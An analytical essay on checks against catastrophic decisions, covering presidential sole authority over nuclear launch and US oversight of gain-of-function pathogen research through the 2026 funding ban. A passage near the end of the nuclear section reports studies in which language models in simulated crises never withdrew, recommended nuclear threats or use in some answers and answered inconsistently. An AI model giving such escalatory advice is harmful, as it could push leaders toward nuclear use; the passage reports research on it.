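The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch began as a restraint on the army. Under the July 1945 order to use atomic bombs on Japan, commanders were to drop additional bombs as soon as these were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ruled that nobody could use another without his express permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Congress gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission in 1946, and in 1948 a National Security Council paper reserved the decision to use them for the president.

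Whitlark traces the legal basis to the same summer, when the president's power as commander-in-chief came to cover the bomb by default. Truman had put a check on his generals, but nobody created one for the president, presumably because people were more worried about an officer acting on his own.

By the end of the 1950s the Soviet Union was building missiles that could reach the United States in about half an hour. A president would have little time to consult anyone and might die in the attack. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan therefore let military commanders launch in some circumstances (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*), so "sole" authority has not always meant that only one person could start a nuclear war.

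In 1972, Senator William Fulbright tried to bar the president from using nuclear weapons without a declaration of war. He failed, and the courts have not intervened. Interest in reform tends to rise when many members of Congress distrust the president, as they did Richard Nixon and Donald Trump. Reform then looks like a judgment on that president, which gives his party a reason to vote against it.

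### How emotion makes a threat credible

Defenders of sole authority say it supports deterrence, which depends on rivals believing the president's threats. But rivals have reason to doubt those threats, since a rational president would never launch against a country that could destroy his own in return.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kind of threat that "leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers chained together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where he might slip. Governments in a crisis similarly raise the risk of war by putting forces on alert or sending ships and aircraft near the enemy, and the side that can bear less risk gives way.

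In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's account of chance leaves out the leader's behavior, which emotion makes hard to predict. If a plane strays or a warning shot hits a ship, nuclear war follows only if a leader then decides to launch. They describe three ways this behavior can introduce chance.

One risk is that a leader may mistake an accident for a deliberate act, because leaders tend to overrate both their own control of events and their opponent's. Another is a failure of self-control, in which a leader acts out of panic, humiliation or a wish for revenge, or believes a false alarm. Of these, the wish for revenge is the most useful for deterrence, because an enemy can reasonably expect angry survivors to retaliate even though they would gain nothing by it once their country is in ruins.

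The third is a lack of control over others. A commander with the authority to launch may do so against the leader's wishes. In a limited war, the enemy also decides whether to escalate.

Pauly and McDermott illustrate their theory with historical examples but do not measure how much emotion adds to a threat. Still, the credibility of nuclear retaliation is hard to explain without something like their theory. McDermott (2026) has since called the usual assumptions about human psychology behind deterrence "dubious at best".

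The theory also makes reform harder to judge, because the emotions that a check is meant to restrain may help to deter attack. This worry seems strongest for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States, but a check would matter least then, because the defense secretary would probably be as angry as the president and would consent. If a foreign leader had merely humiliated the president, the secretary would be less likely to share his anger and could block the launch.

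Faking anger is difficult. In 1969 Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was angry enough to do anything, a plan he called the madman theory. He sent 18 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, and told Henry Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that he was "out of control". Nguyen Co Thach, a Vietnamese official, later said his government had seen that Nixon was withdrawing troops and that his military leverage was shrinking. The bluff won no concessions, and two bombers flew so close together that the air force later called the operation unsafe.

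### Officers who held back

People often cite the submarine B-59 as proof that a second consent can prevent nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo, had lost contact with Moscow, and was so hot that men were fainting. In the familiar story, Captain Valentin Savitsky and the political officer agreed to fire the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, refused to give the required third consent.

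The testimony doesn't fully support that story. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board, recalled decades later that Savitsky had furiously ordered the torpedo readied. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the other two and decided to surface, without a formal vote. Other submarine commanders doubted that he ever gave the order. Arkhipov said the main danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and Savitsky could have thought he was under attack.

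In all the accounts, an exhausted captain could have mistaken harassment for war. If Orlov is right, colleagues helped Savitsky regain his self-control, but this does not show that a rule gave Arkhipov a veto. Arkhipov was also on only one of the four submarines sent to Cuba. He held the same rank as Savitsky, and a junior officer might have found it harder to object.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in the other well-known case, had no veto either. He was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the system reported an American missile launch and then several more. Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He correctly reported a malfunction.

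Schwartz and Horowitz say that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation immediately. The leaders might also have waited for ground radar, which showed nothing, so it is too strong to say that he alone prevented a war. But his decision kept frightened leaders from being told that a false alarm was real. His job was to pass on what the system detected, and a more obedient officer might have done so.

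### Officials who tried to restrain a president

In the weeks before Nixon resigned in August 1974, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs not to carry out the president's military orders without checking with him. In another version, he told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or Kissinger. Executive Functions notes that the record remains contested, and Whitlark calls the legal authority for such steps questionable. Nixon gave no launch order, so we don't know whether the commanders would have followed Schlesinger's instructions.

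General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a similar step on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. According to *Peril*, by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he told senior officers in the Pentagon's command centre that he had to be involved in any launch, and made each of them confirm it. Milley later told the Senate that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health and had followed the established procedure. By law the chairman advises the president and does not command forces. Milley stayed within that role if he was only reminding officers to consult him, but if he meant to block an order, he was claiming a power that Congress had never given him.

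Informal checks like these have a drawback even when the official means well, because they depend on unelected people being willing to obstruct an elected president. Presidents can also prevent these checks by appointing people who are unlikely to obstruct them.

That possibility was central to the argument over Trump and Iran in 2026. In January the *New York Times* asked Trump whether anything limited his global powers, and he named "My own morality. My own mind." During the war with Iran that followed, Executive Functions argued that nothing else would keep him from using nuclear weapons there. It argued that government lawyers would probably offer little resistance, because they had already accepted the White House's version of the facts when they approved strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs.

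The article warns that little prevents a president from ordering a nuclear strike, but offers no evidence that Trump planned one. An essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs called his remark typical of nuclear decision-making, because the world has always relied on leaders with launch authority to stay calm.

### A second consent

The Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025 (H.R. 3564) would replace these improvised checks with a legal one. According to a summary from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Scott Peters, the president could not use nuclear weapons first unless the defense secretary certified to congressional leaders that the strike was valid and legal. The bill makes exceptions for defending the country and its allies from nuclear attack.

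Several proposals would limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed barring any nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and explicitly authorised nuclear use. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman wanted the defense secretary to confirm that the order came from the president and the attorney general to confirm that it was legal. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin have proposed requiring at least one other person to agree to a launch, according to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*. They would also drop plans to launch on warning of an attack that has not yet landed.

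Whitlark opposes adding anyone else to the launch process. She argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress, and that even two more officials would cause delay. Her main concern is what scholars call the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise. If enemies think another official might refuse, they may doubt that the weapons will always work. Allies who rely on American protection may doubt it too, and build their own nuclear weapons.

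She would rather teach presidents about nuclear weapons, have them practise making decisions, and involve Congress in peacetime. These are procedural rules, so they do not change the president's authority. She concedes that politicians may avoid exercises for fear that a poor performance will leak.

Speed is a weak argument for letting the president decide alone when the United States is choosing whether to use nuclear weapons first. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, sees "little benefit to sole presidential authority in situations that are not time critical", as NTI's *Risky Business* reports. But Whitlark's point about allies still matters, because some of them count on a possible American nuclear response to a conventional invasion. The hardest case is a president who thinks an enemy is about to launch and wants to strike first, because either waiting or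 acting on a false alarm could be disastrous.

Some invented numbers help to show the trade-off. Suppose that a decision-maker wrongly approves 1 per cent of launches that should not happen and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of those that should. Now require the agreement of a second person with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first person's. A wrongful launch needs both to make a mistake:

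0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

A needed launch goes ahead only if both agree, so its chance of failing is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or 9.75 per cent

Requiring a second person's consent makes a wrongful launch 100 times less likely, a reduction of 0.99 percentage points, but nearly doubles the chance that a needed launch fails, an increase of 4.75 percentage points. If both errors were equally harmful, the requirement would be worthwhile only if occasions for a wrongful launch were at least 4.8 times as common as occasions for a needed one.

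For first use, that condition seems easy to meet. Presidents have had many chances to start a nuclear war since 1945, and it is hard to name one they should have taken. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken launch, because the president can make his case again an hour later, while nobody can recall a missile. The condition is harder to meet during an attack, which helps explain why H.R. 3564 makes an exception for that case.

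### Why obedience matters

The calculation assumes that the second person judges independently. If he instead goes along with the president nine times out of ten and uses his own judgment the tenth time, the chance of a wrongful launch becomes 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.9 per cent.

| Whose agreement is needed | Chance that a wrongful launch goes ahead | Chance that a needed launch fails |
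|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% |
| Two people who judge independently | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two people, the second usually obedient | 0.9% | 5.5% |

An obedient second person causes few delays but also prevents few mistakes. The same would be true of someone who shared the president's biases, as the earlier calculations about groups showed.

Obedience can be strong even in people whose training should make them object. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose on the label. Twenty-one prepared to do it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. So people can be less obedient when they know the facts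 and can talk to colleagues, but a president giving an order in a crisis may allow little time to learn the facts or discuss them.

The air force wants missile crews to obey valid orders, because hesitation would undermine deterrence. In 1973 Major Harold Hering asked during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. Someone above the crews has to judge the president's reasons if the crews are not supposed to do so themselves.

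The defense secretary may not be independent enough to check a president's launch order, since the president appoints him and can dismiss him. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. If three officials each independently have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to an order, the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. H.R. 3564 would make the secretary put his judgment before congressional leaders, which might encourage him to be careful, but those leaders could not protect his job. A congressional leader would be safer from dismissal but slower to reach and less informed.

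The order in which people speak matters too. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf has drawn attention to the effect of the president giving an opinion first in the launch meeting, according to Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world*. Asking advisers for their views before the president speaks would take very little time, although they may already know what he wants to hear.

### When safeguards cause accidents

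Adding a safeguard can also create new ways for things to go wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) after studying the records of American nuclear forces. Engineers add backups because two devices are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. Sagan found that backups also make a system more complicated, so its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for.

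On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them from taking off.

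The air force also kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether there had been an attack or just a breakdown. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed near the base with four thermonuclear bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the flights were supposed to prevent.

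Sagan later added that people behave differently when they know there is a backup. They may check less carefully because someone else will check too, or take more risks because they feel safer. A defense secretary might assume that the president has already heard every objection, while the president might rely on the secretary to catch mistakes.

None of the near-misses Sagan describes led to nuclear war, and safeguards that work leave less of a record than those that fail. His evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how safeguards fail than for judging whether they do more harm than good. It is a stronger argument against adding machines and alarms than against requiring one more person's consent, although that person would need a reliable link to the president.

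### Experiments on the decision to launch

Researchers can simulate a president's decision about whether to launch, though they can't observe a real one. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran it from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Participants played the president, learned of an incoming nuclear attack, and had a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the attack destroyed American land-based missiles.

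Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, which draws on an interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants launched, even when advisers warned them that the attack was uncertain or might be a false alarm. Weiner said that people under pressure fell back on familiar military language and tried harder to protect the missiles than human lives. The United States could still respond if it lost its land-based missiles, because it also has missiles on submarines, which would survive such an attack.

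This study was small, and its participants knew that nobody would die. A real president would have more experience and more reason to hesitate. But presidents also get little practice at this decision, and the deadline in the simulation is realistic.

In a separate survey experiment, Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025). Some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose not to strike. She wants every presidential briefing to present "don't launch" as prominently as the other options. Unlike requiring a second person's consent, this would not delay a launch or limit the president's authority.

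In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States was expected to win, but a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. When the article respondents read mentioned no American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with half when 40,000 American deaths were expected.

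Other participants first chose between continuing the war and a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, and 27.6 per cent preferred the strike. The researchers then added the option of a strike that would kill 100,000. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller strike, which many people called better or the lesser evil. Adding the larger strike for people who had first seen only the smaller one made almost no difference. An adviser could therefore make nuclear use acceptable by offering a smaller strike beside a very large one.

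Slovic and colleagues also counted how many of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, each person held. The most punitive people were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to favour a strike, and punitiveness explained much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats. The respondents had no responsibility for the result. But presidents have punitive attitudes too, and under sole authority no one can overrule a decision shaped by them.

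### Automated launch

A government could also hand the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still had to act.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation would make a threat more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Vladimir Putin would make the final decision in one version, and a computer would launch automatically in the other.

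In the first study, of 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of a nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat that left Putin in control. It also raised the estimated risk of an accidental strike by over 13 points. A second study, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but it was no longer significantly better at making people back down.

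The third study, of 117 members of Parliament, found almost the opposite. The members thought a strike was about equally likely with automation (39.1 per cent) and without it (38.5 per cent), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line if a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates for a machine, or thought it would be easier to explain backing down to one.

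These effects are uneven. Participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which a real government might struggle to prove. Still, the effects fit Pauly and McDermott's theory in one respect. A leader's threat is frightening partly because he may lose control of himself. Automation is another way to lose control, and it would also remove anyone in Petrov's position.

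Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). AI could still influence those decisions by giving advice. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. None chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a time limit.

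Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times. In crises, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes the experiment as a game between two invented countries in which only the language varied.

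Developers have since released newer models, and answers in a game or multiple-choice test may not match the advice a model would give with real intelligence reports. A model has an advantage over a defense secretary because it cannot fear for its job. But in Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, so a president who disliked the first answer could often get a different one by asking again.

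## Review of research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Many laboratories could start a pandemic by accident, whereas only nine governments can start a nuclear war. Some virologists alter viruses so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural strains threaten people. Their work is the disputed part of gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism a new ability. American officials have assumed that the federal government pays for most of this work, so the main safeguard has been a review before the government awards a grant.

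### From the influenza dispute to the funding pause

In 2011 two teams supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu pass between mammals. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it has not spread easily between people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, at first recommended unanimously that journals leave the details out of the teams' papers, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The board then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such work and did not resume until January 2013, according to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

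The board could only decide who would read about viruses that already existed. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, later argued that the government should ask at the outset whether anyone should do an experiment.

The first new rules, issued in March 2012, covered research that others could misuse. Agencies could require a plan to reduce the risk and, if milder measures were not enough, classify the research or stop funding it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). In September 2014 the government also required scientists working with any of 15 dangerous agents to alert their institutions, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported.

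Several federal laboratories had safety lapses that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out live anthrax that they thought was dead, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they showed that even leading laboratories make mistakes. In October the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 projects that included such experiments, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

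### Credit for being first

A scientist's status, which brings grants, jobs and students, depends largely on published discoveries. Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, so a team that delays an experiment to make it safer risks losing the credit to a rival. The two flu papers show that a rival can be close to the same result.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of these experiments, thinks the top journals make the problem worse. He told Yascha Mounk in an interview that the flu studies taught biologists about as much as many papers in lesser journals, and that *Science* and *Nature* published them because they were shocking. He does not want a system in which "the more dangerous your experiment, the more prestigious the publication". Some virologists privately told The New Atlantis that they worried journals favour experiments on real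 viruses over safer alternatives such as computer simulations.

There is little direct evidence that competition for credit makes laboratories less safe. Lipsitch and the virologists gave opinions, and neither compared accidents in laboratories that were racing with accidents in others. The nearest evidence is *Race to the Bottom* (2025), a study of research quality by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who looked at biologists who work out protein structures. More important proteins attracted more competition, and teams working on them finished sooner but produced less accurate structures. Haste might also make people careless with a virus, but the study did not examine laboratory accidents.

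A better study would need reliable accident records, which may not exist. Lipsitch says that even people who run high-security laboratories acknowledge that accidents are underreported, because staff have little to gain by reporting them.

Funders have a mixed motive too, since an agency earns status from the discoveries it pays for. In remarks reported by Medical Xpress in 2015, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama said that NIH tries both to promote research and to stop dangerous research, and that these aims are "sometimes" at odds. NIH would have this conflict even without lobbying or regulatory capture by scientists. Fukuyama wanted a new regulator instead.

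### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous research can go ahead too often even if no scientist cares about credit. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several groups can each act alone, the research goes ahead even if only the most optimistic group thinks it should.

Suppose that ten laboratories are considering the same experiment, which is in fact too dangerous to do. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

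1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So there is a 65 per cent chance that somebody does the experiment, even though each laboratory judges correctly nine times out of ten. With 20 laboratories, the chance is 88 per cent. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Real laboratories read the same papers and share some of the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead. If they all made exactly the same judgment, that chance would be only 10 per cent. Competition for credit raises it. If the hope of a famous paper raised each laboratory's chance of error from 10 to 15 per cent, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 65 to 80 per cent.

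Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that a group in this position should give weight to what the others think, for example by holding back unless most of them agree. This is hard for scientists who would lose credit by waiting, but a shared reviewer can hold projects back for them. If an independent reviewer with the same 10 per cent error rate had to approve every project, the chance that at least one laboratory went ahead would fall to about 10 per cent. The benefit depends greatly on how projects reach the reviewer. If the reviewer saw only half of them, chosen at random, the chance would be 43 per cent.

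### The 2017 framework in use

The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing research on what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The term meant pathogens that were likely to spread widely and cause serious illness in people, and that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful. The framework did not cover natural viruses, disease surveillance or vaccine development.

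An agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. If so, the agency referred it to a group of officials in the department. They considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work equally well, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Their advice did not bind the agency, which made the final funding decision.

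The group reviewed only four projects, which the department's preparedness agency, ASPR, describes in *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, handled all four.

| Year of referral | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Two bird flu studies caught by the 2014 pause | The group approved both with changes, and NIAID released the money in 2019 |
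| 2019 | An influenza research programme | NIAID paid only for the parts that did not enhance a pathogen |
| 2024 | A project made up mainly of enhancement work | NIAID paid for none of it |

ASPR and GAO disagree about the 2019 case. ASPR says the group found the enhancement work unacceptable as proposed. GAO says the group found the project acceptable with more safeguards, and that NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhancement work. The reviewers restrained the funder in ASPR's account, but in GAO's the funder was more cautious than its reviewers, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Fukuyama's worry about mixed motives.

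GAO's main criticism was that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", the standard for referring proposals. One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean anything from more likely than not to certain. Officials at the department and the CDC agreed that the wording left room for interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, yet NIAID had instructed its staff, in its own guidance, to refer a proposal if in doubt. GAO recommended a clear standard in January 2023, and the department was still working on one in March 2025, according to GAO.

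The group had no formal power, but GAO found that NIAID had written the group's recommendations into the grant terms of both studies that went ahead. The 2017 review process was weaker at the referral stage, because the group could review only the studies a funder chose to send.

### Did few referrals mean failure or deterrence?

Two of the four projects were left over from before the pause, so the framework produced only two new referrals in about seven years. It may have deterred researchers from proposing work that would face a long review and probable refusal, or NIH may have missed projects it should have referred. The definition was also narrow, so there may have been few to refer.

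The best-known case suggests that the framework missed some risks. NIH paid the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to study bat coronaviruses, and some of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH officials told GAO that the project fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people, and nobody expected the experiments to make them more dangerous. But in October 2021, NIH told Congress that mice given one altered virus had unexpectedly become sicker, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the claim about reporting. NIH also said that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it.

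A rule based on what researchers expect will miss surprises like this one. The framework also did not cover research that the department did not fund, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much private research of this kind existed. The government sometimes depended on luck even in the CDC's separate laboratory inspection programme. In 2021 the CDC extended its controls to certain laboratory-made coronaviruses after an official at one institution volunteered that the institution was planning an experiment.

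Evidence for deterrence is harder to find, because researchers leave little trace of a proposal they decide not to write. NIAID's refusal to pay for any enhancement work in the two new cases would have given them a reason not to apply. But deterrence can't explain the EcoHealth grant, since its researchers did apply and NIH did not refer their proposal for review. The record therefore shows some failure to refer proposals, but not how many researchers were deterred. An independent review of a random sample of unreferred proposals would have helped to show how common each problem was.

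### A new policy stopped the day before it began

The Biden administration issued a replacement in May 2024. It combined the review of enhanced pathogens with the older rules on misuse and covered more experiments than before, though fewer than an earlier draft (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

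Universities had prepared to follow the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 18 June, NIH gave institutions until the end of the month to search their portfolios for such research (Elliott, 2025). The replacement policy came out almost 11 months after the 120-day deadline.

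According to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, 40 projects were on hold after the 2025 review, about half of them on tuberculosis. That is ten times the number that the 2017 group reviewed, but most of the tuberculosis projects would not have met the earlier definition, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Lipsitch told Mounk that some of the suspended studies raised legitimate concerns, while others posed no reasonable risk of causing a pandemic.

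### The 2026 prohibition

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. Research falls under the ban if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

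- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

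Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. A single review body for the whole government must examine it before an agency can fund it. The policy also bars funding for life-science research involving countries or foreign institutions that the government lists as of concern.

| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | Those likely to cause a human pandemic | Any that can harm people, animals, plants or supplies |
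| Who first flags a project | The funding agency | The researcher, then the institution and the agency |
| Reviewers | Officials whose names the department kept secret | Officials and outside experts whose names the body must provide |
| Check on unflagged projects | None by the review group | The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of "no" answers each year |
| Enhancement work with large benefits | An agency could pay for it | No federal money if it meets the definition |

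A researcher whose project turns out to meet the definition must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The government can cancel the funding of anyone who breaks the rules and bar them from federal life-science grants for up to five years. It may also treat a scientist's violation as a violation by the employer. The same penalties can apply to a researcher who fails to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous.

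CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's implementation date. That fits one passage of the policy, which gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, but another passage gives them 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. Projects already on hold must wait until the guidance and the review body are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

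### How much judgment a ban removes

Under the earlier framework, officials asked whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks. A ban is a form of self-binding because it settles that question in advance. An agency that wants a discovery can no longer persuade itself that an experiment is worth the danger. A ban also weakens the unilateralist's curse among laboratories that depend on federal money, because the most optimistic laboratory can no longer decide on its own to go ahead.

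But officials still have to decide what the ban covers by judging whether a risk is "substantial" and whether its consequences would be "significant", much as their predecessors had to interpret "reasonably anticipated". Under a footnote to the definition, they should also weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medical products. Applying the definition therefore still partly involves weighing benefits against risks, and an agency that wants to fund a project can argue that it isn't "dangerous".

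NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the first explicit prohibition and the promise of independent assessments (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Lipsitch makes a stronger argument for a ban in his interview with Mounk. He says that a result from one flu strain may not hold for another, and that scientists can learn much of the same information by studying single viral proteins. He therefore counts only the benefit that a dangerous experiment adds beyond the next best use of the money, and he thinks this is rarely enough to justify putting the world at risk.

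Defenders of the research reply that nobody can predict what scientists will learn from an experiment. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should spend on safer facilities and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. One gap under the 2017 framework was that nobody outside the funding agencies checked the proposals those agencies did not refer.

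The wording worries even people who favour strict rules. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

A researcher who flags a harmless project loses some months, while one who fails to flag a dangerous project could lose five years of funding. That penalty should end the shortage of referrals, but it also gives scientists a reason to drop useful work that might be classed as dangerous, even if that was not the aim. Each extra approval adds to the problem. A proposal may have to satisfy the researcher, the institution's review committee, its designated official, the funding agency and the new review body. Because any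 of them can stop a project, the most cautious one decides for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe projects, independently of the others, 41 per cent of safe projects (1 − 0.9⁵) would be stopped.

### Anger over COVID-19

The Trump administration presented the 2025 order partly as a response to the pandemic. At the signing, Trump said, "I think I said that from Day 1, that it leaked out" (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025). The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), opens by blaming the Biden administration for allowing dangerous research with too little oversight.

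The appraisal-tendency framework predicts this blame and certainty in angry people. The evidence about the virus's origin does not justify certainty. Some American intelligence agencies favour a laboratory leak, mostly with low or moderate confidence, while mainstream scientific opinion still favours an animal source. Lipsitch says there is no definitive evidence either way.

Yet the case for strict review does not depend on how COVID-19 began. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 probably came from a laboratory, and SARS later escaped from several. Anger over COVID-19 may have drawn attention to a danger that specialists had been arguing about since 2011. Lipsitch told Mounk that he would have given the 2025 order a grade of about 95 per cent if another administration had issued it, and that some of the people who worked on it had also worked on the 2024 policy. So anger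 does not seem to have determined the order's basic content.

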